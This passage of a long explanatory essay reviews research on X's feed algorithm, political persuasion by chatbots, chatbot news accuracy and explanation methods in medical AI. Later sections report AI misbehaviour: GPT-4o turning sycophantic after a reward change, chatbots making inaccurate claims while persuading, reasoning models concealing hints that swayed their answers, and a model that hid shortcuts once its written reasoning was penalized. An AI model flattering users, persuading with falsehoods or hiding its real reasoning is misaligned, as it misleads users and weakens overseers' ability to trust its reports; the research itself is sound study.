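X let people choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

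Random assignment created two experiments. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic one and 626 stayed where they were. Among those who began on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one and 1,918 stayed. The results were very different:

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Effect of switching off, in percentage points |
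|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. Imprecision alone doesn't explain this, since that part of the experiment was about three times as large as the part that tested switching it on. For policy priorities, the published figures imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points lower to 3.1 points higher, which rules out a fall as large as the rise among people who switched the algorithm on.

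The estimates for switching the algorithm on are less precise. The true effect on policy priorities could be anywhere from less than one point to nearly nine. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policies and current events into a single index, which reduces the risk of picking out a few chance results. Switching the algorithm on moved this index by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle to a position more conservative than about 55% of people. This shift is small for one person, but a feed algorithm affects many people at once.

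The algorithm did not change which party people supported or how hostile they felt toward the other party's supporters, which researchers call affective polarization. On a combined measure of the two, switching the algorithm on had an effect of −0.004 standard deviations and switching it off had an effect of 0.002, both almost zero. People seem to have changed some of their views on that summer's issues without changing parties. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

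### Why the effect might last

To see what the algorithm promoted, the team asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. An LLM labelled the posts, and people checked a sample of its labels. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. After adjusting for differences between users, conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in both feeds, as might be expected in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

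The algorithm boosted liberal and conservative activists almost equally, raising their shares of posts in the feed by 3.1 and 2.8 percentage points respectively. But people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists and no more likely to follow liberal ones. Someone who had studied only the ranking of activists' posts would not have predicted this.

Gauthier and colleagues believe that these new follows explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so if the algorithm has led someone to follow a conservative activist, that activist's posts will keep appearing after the user leaves the algorithmic feed. The team found evidence for this in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in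 their feeds than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment.

This is good evidence that the algorithm changed whom people followed, but weaker evidence that the new accounts kept their opinions from changing back. The team did not randomly assign anyone to follow activists, and only 3.7 percentage points more people followed any conservative account. People who have been persuaded of something can also go on believing it without daily reminders. A direct test would switch each person's algorithm on and then off again, but the team assigned each person only one feed.

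The people who had the algorithm switched on also differed from those who had it switched off. Those who began on the chronological feed had deliberately changed the default setting, and they were slightly older and more likely to be white and to have a college degree. The results stayed much the same when the team reweighted the groups to match on these traits. But people who want more control over their feed might also react differently to an algorithm, and adjusting for age or education can't rule that out.

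### Another look at the Meta experiments

Gauthier and colleagues also found no detectable effect on attitudes in the half of the X experiment that most resembled Meta's, in which users switched from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. But switching the algorithm on had a clear effect. The Meta studies are therefore evidence that replacing Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed shortly before an election does not undo whatever influence the ranking had on users. They don't show that it had no influence.

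Other research fits this interpretation. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarized. Leaving the platform removes posts from accounts people already follow, while a chronological feed keeps them. A similar experiment in 2020 found that leaving Facebook reduced support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

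None of this shows that Facebook's algorithm changed opinions, or in which direction. The two companies' systems had opposite effects on how much political content people saw. Facebook and Instagram users saw more of it without the ranked feed, while on X, political posts made up 50.2% of the algorithmic feed and 46.5% of the chronological one. Both companies rank posts by predicted reactions, but that similarity is not enough to apply the X result to Facebook.

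The result may not describe today's X either, because the company has replaced its ranking model since 2023. Gauthier and colleagues add that a platform can change its algorithm even during a study without telling the researchers. They tested active users in one country, in a summer when prosecutors were pursuing Trump and a year before Musk publicly endorsed him. An earlier study they cite found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content after Twitter introduced it in 2016, before Musk bought the company. A conservative tilt can therefore arise without Musk as owner, but we can't infer from this what caused the one in 2023.

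Participants also reported their own attitudes, and they knew which feed they were using, though they had little reason to connect the feed with a question about Ukraine. The data on followed accounts is more reliable in this respect because the researchers collected it from X, but only 2,387 participants supplied usable accounts. Nobody measured whether the algorithm changed how people voted.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

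Comparing two whole feeds cannot show which posts affect people's opinions. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content in the feed. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server, which reordered the posts in about three seconds. X did not have to cooperate or reveal how its ranking worked.

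The server used an LLM to look for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. It counted a post as hostile if the post contained at least four. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw in the first three days, before the researchers changed the feeds. For the next week, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for one group. In a separate experiment, it added more of them to another group's feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds were unchanged.

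Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made these feelings 2.11 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to the growth in hostility between American parties over about three years. Both intervals come close to zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone, but they are more convincing together because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects of similar size. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, so few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

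It is unclear how long the change lasts, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using X, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the final survey.

Piccardi's team found an effect on affective polarization and Gauthier's team did not, but the results are compatible. Piccardi's extension removed about 91% of participants' exposure to hostile posts, a much more targeted change than the switch between X's two feeds in Gauthier's study. Gauthier's team did not measure how much hostile content each feed contained. The extension experiment shows that a ranking algorithm can change how people feel about their political opponents. It does not show that X's own algorithm makes those feelings worse.

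Piccardi and colleagues think X probably amplifies hostile posts, because political posts got more engagement than others in their data. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. If this is generally true, ranking by engagement would promote all political posts, and a platform could demote the hostile ones without losing much engagement. The team found no significant effect on the time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted, and concluded that any effect was probably small. But the data don't rule out a large drop in reposting. People reposted 0.46% of the posts they saw when the extension demoted hostile content, compared with 0.74% in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, reposting fell by more than a third. A company that depends on engagement would want to know whether the drop was real before changing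 its feed.

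## What do chatbots do to political beliefs and to the news people receive?

A chatbot writes its own arguments and can answer a user's objections one by one, whereas a feed ranking algorithm can only choose among posts people have already written. Experiments show that a conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions considerably, at least for a while. Researchers have also partly explained why, without looking inside the models.

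### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 LLMs instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Their agreement rose an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

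The team varied the models, their instructions and their post-training to see which of these affected the results. It also used an LLM to check the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims and compared a sample of the LLM's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
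| Selecting the most persuasive replies, in open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 | Higher when post-training was the same |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, in companies' own models | +0.63 | – |
| Giving the model information about the user | +0.43 | – |

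Tailoring arguments to each user, which many people had feared would make chatbots persuasive, had the smallest effect. Model size had a larger effect, but post-training could matter more than size. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.19 points predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

To select persuasive replies, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would persuade the user. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the second model picked one. They count this as post-training, although it doesn't change the chatbot's parameters. They report that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. Selecting replies lifted a small open model from about 6 points to about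 9, enough to match the older GPT-4o, but it added little to models that companies had already post-trained heavily. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations had no clear effect.

The proposed explanation is that chatbots persuade by making many factual claims. Of eight strategies the team tried, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best (10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can"). Storytelling helped less, and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

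Many of the added claims were wrong. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it had to use facts. On average, chatbots made 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate. The team estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. A user of that chatbot would therefore receive between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

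The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is only mildly comforting, because people also fail to notice false claims. In a later study by some of the same researchers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

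### What the number of claims predicts

This regularity holds across many models and is the kind of experimental knowledge Rahimi and Recht asked for in 2017. But the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. Telling a model to use facts may also change its tone or the length of its answers, which could matter too.

Two later experiments make the explanation more convincing. In a study of voters, described below, a chatbot became far less persuasive when researchers stopped it from using facts. The other experiment tested the 2025 paper's suggestion that a machine able to produce information almost instantly might beat even the best human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues,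 had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the LLMs moved people by 4.6 points more than that.

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the LLMs wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the LLMs to roughly human speed and length, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of humans and machines, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The restriction changed speed and length as well as the number of claims, so it still doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, but the prediction about human experts was correct.

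The chatbots that best change people's opinions are not necessarily the best at getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had LLMs urge British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting people to sign (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques). The strategies and models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers could compare only 15 combinations in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a weak relation. Still, a campaign that chose its chatbot by its effect on opinions could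 easily choose the wrong one for getting people to act.

The number of claims is also a poor guide to how long an effect will last. When the researchers in the debaters study contacted participants again five to ten months later, the LLMs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A developer also cannot use the rule to predict how persuasive or accurate its next model will be, so someone has to let people talk to the model and then check its claims.

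### From the laboratory to the 2026 midterms

Opinions about policies are often easier to change than votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that, in the American experiment with more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who favoured the other side shifted by about ten points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for television advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

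In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right. Vargiu and Nai (2025) single this out as a concern in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The models had instructions to be truthful, so an operator can't assume the same instruction will work equally well for both sides.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and researchers had paid them to listen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. In the summer before the 2026 US midterm elections, they recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to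 three groups. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by an estimated 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion would have changed it by an estimated 1 point, which the experiment could not distinguish from zero.

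The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. The team had chosen the topic because it is relevant to jobs, money and AI, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Yet after five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The team then added an economics story to each user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised that share to 60% by the end.

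But lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. Even if the entire effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, the effect on them was about 0.034/0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is a much weaker argument than a conversation devoted to the subject. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while opinions changed by a remark in August had until late September to change back.

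Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a company that wanted a large effect would have to persuade openly, where users and regulators could see it. This is good evidence about a cautious operator and a little-discussed policy, but weaker evidence about elections, because the experiment did not try to change anyone's vote and ended five weeks before polling day. It also leaves out users who start political conversations themselves. The day before the vote, McQue reported that millions of Americans were asking chatbots about the election and that some chatbots recommended candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). Campaigns also experimented during the midterms with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*,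 2026).

None of this evidence measures whether chatbots changed votes in 2026. MIT researchers studied what chatbots told voters about that year's races but thought it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

### Conspiracy beliefs and common ground

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs by quickly producing relevant facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one as misleading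 and none as false.

The result has held up well. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. The result is also impressive because many psychologists had thought that people hold such beliefs to satisfy emotional needs, so evidence would have little effect. General rebuttals may have failed because they didn't address the evidence that each person found convincing.

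The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. It raised belief about as much as it lowered it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, so truthfulness gives some protection, but the operator decides whether to give that instruction. A campaign against conspiracy theories would also face the problem that Velez's team met, since the people it is mainly meant to reach may never start the conversation.

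A chatbot need not take a side. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an AI mediator they built. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. An LLM drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to choose a draft, the members criticise it, and the LLM revises it.

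The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were ordinary participants, not professionals. The groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms as well as to the majority's view. The system doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on a statement that is wrong. The experiments still show what developers can achieve when they train a model to find agreement and then measure whether people agree.

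### What chatbots tell people about the news

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics probably want information rather than a debate. About 10% of respondents to an international survey now use chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised the broadest test of chatbots' answers about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports how journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem, found in 31% of the answers, was sourcing, such as attributing a claim to a broadcaster that had never made it.

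Gemini was responsible for much of this. It had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while the EBU and BBC report a rate below 25% for each of the others. If the four assistants gave about equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged roughly 17%. Results had improved since an earlier BBC test, which found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news. ASIS International reports that the figure was 37% in the BBC's part of the new study, which is the part comparable with that test.

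Broadcasters have a stake in this subject, because chatbots use their reporting and compete for their audience. Their journalists' judgements may still be right, but a wrong attribution may matter more to a broadcaster than to a reader who has received a correct fact. The EBU does not appear to have published another round. In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 results, although companies had replaced many of the tested models by then.

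Newer tests by others give a mixed picture. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The failure rate rises to 90% if biased answers and poor choices of source also count, so it depends heavily on what the testers regard as a failure. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum, but they sometimes presented old information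 as current, or rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

These figures can't show a trend, because each group asked different questions and counted different faults. Most also lack a comparison. A researcher who studies digital persuasion told NPR that chatbots should be judged against existing search tools, which were never neutral either. One randomised study made that comparison, and its title gives the result: *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2026). The news tests measured only the accuracy of the chatbots' answers. As with medical chatbots, the accuracy of what users believe afterwards is a separate question.

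### Small changes by the operator

An operator can change what a chatbot tells all its users with a single change to the system, sometimes by accident. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes to post-training that had each looked helpful alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on the usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but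 none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company released the model.

The trial with users was a real experiment, but it measured their approval, which was a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them. OpenAI might have predicted how the rewards would interact if it had had a theory of training. It had none, so it depended on somebody thinking of the right test.

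A chatbot's operator gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Changing this prompt can change the chatbot's behaviour without retraining, as Grok's failures in 2025 showed. Velez and colleagues recall that in May, Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

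In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. In its apology, xAI said that a software update had accidentally restored some old instructions for about 16 hours, and that the underlying model was not at fault. The company removed and varied parts of the instructions to find out which ones mattered. It blamed lines that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should keep its replies engaging. xAI said that together these lines had led Grok to go along with hateful posts in the same thread instead of objecting to them. Outsiders can't fully check this account, but the method is sound. xAI could have run the same experiment before the update if it had known the old instructions were there, but it says it didn't know.

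## Do explanations of a model's output show how it works?

Most people who use an AI system can't run experiments like xAI's on Grok's instructions. They may instead get an explanation with the output, such as a coloured patch on an X-ray, a list of the items that raised a risk score, or a few paragraphs of reasoning from a chatbot. A post hoc explanation is one that a separate method, or the model itself, produces after the output. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed, and a post hoc explanation can be plausible to a doctor without being faithful.

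### Heat maps and feature scores

A heat map is the same thing as a saliency map, which DeGrave's team used to look for shortcuts in COVID-19 models. Training uses the slope of the loss for each parameter, and the simplest heat map uses the slope of the output score S for each pixel x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A saliency map gives a pixel a strong colour if slightly brightening that pixel would change the model's score for pneumonia a lot. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, measures how sensitive the score is to changes in a late layer of the network instead of the pixels, which gives a coarser map.

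Feature scores do the same job for items in a patient's record. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death with no information about a patient, 16% with only the patient's age, 14% with only the blood pressure, and 30% with both. Age adds 6 points if it is included before blood pressure and 16 if it is included after, so its score is the average, 11. Blood pressure gets 9, and the two scores add up to the 20-point rise. A real model can't leave an item out, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other patients. Innani and colleagues point out that its faithfulness therefore depends on how those values are chosen.

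Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on the model. They took trained networks and replaced the parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, as Zhang and Recht's team had done, and compared the resulting heat maps with those from networks trained on the true labels. If a heat map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on true or shuffled diagnoses, it can't explain how the network connects the scan with the diagnosis.

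Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which give finer detail, failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers the team randomized. Those maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Some other methods were harder to judge. Their maps still showed the shape of a bird after the team had randomized many layers, but the positive and negative values behind the picture no longer matched the original. Someone judging by eye could have accepted a map of a network that had lost most of what it had learned.

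The 2021 paper *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* showed that these results depend on the images. It used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation also passed this test. Failure on ordinary photographs is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but it doesn't prove the method is useless.

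Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, because a map can depend on the model and still reveal very little about it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example in which almost the same map is used to explain why a photograph might show a Siberian husky and why it might show a flute. The map shows which part of the picture the network uses, but not how the network uses it.

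This is a particular problem for a doctor deciding about one patient. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current explanation methods offer doctors "false hope". *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes their argument and replies to it. When a map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't tell whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place, and has to rely on intuition. Ghassemi's team thought the methods could still help people study a model's general behaviour, as DeGrave's team had done.

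Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection applies mainly to images. An item in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor who learns that a prediction depended on a patient's weight and blood sugar can consider whether that makes sense. This would help a doctor notice an absurd reason, but it helps less when the reason sounds sensible, because a feature score measures how much an item changed the prediction, not whether it should have.

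### Models that people can read

When the stakes are high, Rudin recommends replacing explained black boxes with inherently interpretable models, in which a person can read the whole decision rule. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong for some cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

An explanation can predict a model's output accurately and still give the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the simple model could have fitted well even if COMPAS did not use race.

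Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, nearly three in four forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%). Rudin reports that three rules based only on age and past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does.

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk is a good medical example because researchers discovered the problem by reading a model's rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system of readable rules included one that said asthma lowers the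 risk of death, and the researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned this too.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the problem with asthma patients, such as retraining the networks without those patients' data. They still decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and survived more often, so a network could have learned to send them home.

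Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a generalized additive model. It calculates a separate contribution for each item and adds them up:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

The model then converts the score into a probability. A doctor can inspect each f as a graph. The contribution of age, for example, rises from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. The final version had 46 such graphs and 10 more for pairs of items. It had learned the same false association about asthma, but a doctor could see it and remove it by setting asthma's contribution to zero.

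The other graphs showed more suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

The readable model was also accurate, with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model was roughly as good as those networks. But its readability did not stop it from learning something dangerous. Doctors had to read the graphs and know enough about asthma care to recognize the mistake.

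### What readable models cost with images and text

Pneumonia records suit an additive model because each item, unlike a single pixel, already means something to a doctor. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for this kind of data. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that the accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes may be larger for tasks that involve subtle patterns or very many inputs. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, agree with Rudin's general position but concede that simple scoring systems may be inaccurate on complex data. The gap can also be small, as in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), where a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900.

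Rudin expected developers to make image networks partly readable without losing accuracy. A prototype model, for example, compares parts of a new image with typical examples from its training data, so a radiologist can see which earlier case the network treated as similar. According to the survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), several studies report that such models match black boxes on their benchmarks, although they are more complicated to design and train. The evidence comes mostly from classification, such as deciding whether an image shows a disease. None of the 27 studies of segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour) gave such explanations. A prototype also doesn't show which similarity mattered, since two X-rays can look alike because of a tumour or because of a scanner.

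Readable language models are at an earlier stage. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Steerling-8B, an LLM whose computations pass through 33,732 named medical concepts. A user can see which concepts are active and change them. Steerling-8B recognised 51 of 144 dangerous cases in a triage test, while Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary LLM of similar size, recognised 65. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure how much readability reduces performance.

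Switching off the concepts most closely associated with danger should have made Steerling miss more dangerous cases. When the researchers did this, Steerling corrected 17 of its 85 misses and lost 25 of its 47 correct detections. When they switched off random concepts instead, it corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections. The concepts' names were therefore a poor guide to what controlled the answer.

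### A model's own written reasoning

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it. An LLM predicts each word from the words before it, so this reasoning can affect the answer. But other things in the conversation can affect the answer too, and the reasoning may not mention them.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the model argued for its answer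 without acknowledging the hint. Similarly, a medical chatbot could change its advice because a user mentioned that a friend had played down the symptoms, then justify the new advice in purely medical terms.

These hints were artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without them, using pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The estimated rate of such unfaithful reasoning was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Stronger models therefore rarely made this mistake, although the same Claude model usually did not mention the hints in Anthropic's test.

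Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a training run in which penalizing shortcuts in a model's written reasoning led it to take more shortcuts without mentioning them. A company that trains a chatbot to give reassuring reasons could have the same problem. A reviewer who finds something improper in the reasoning has learned something useful, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that nothing improper happened.

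### Looking for the mechanism

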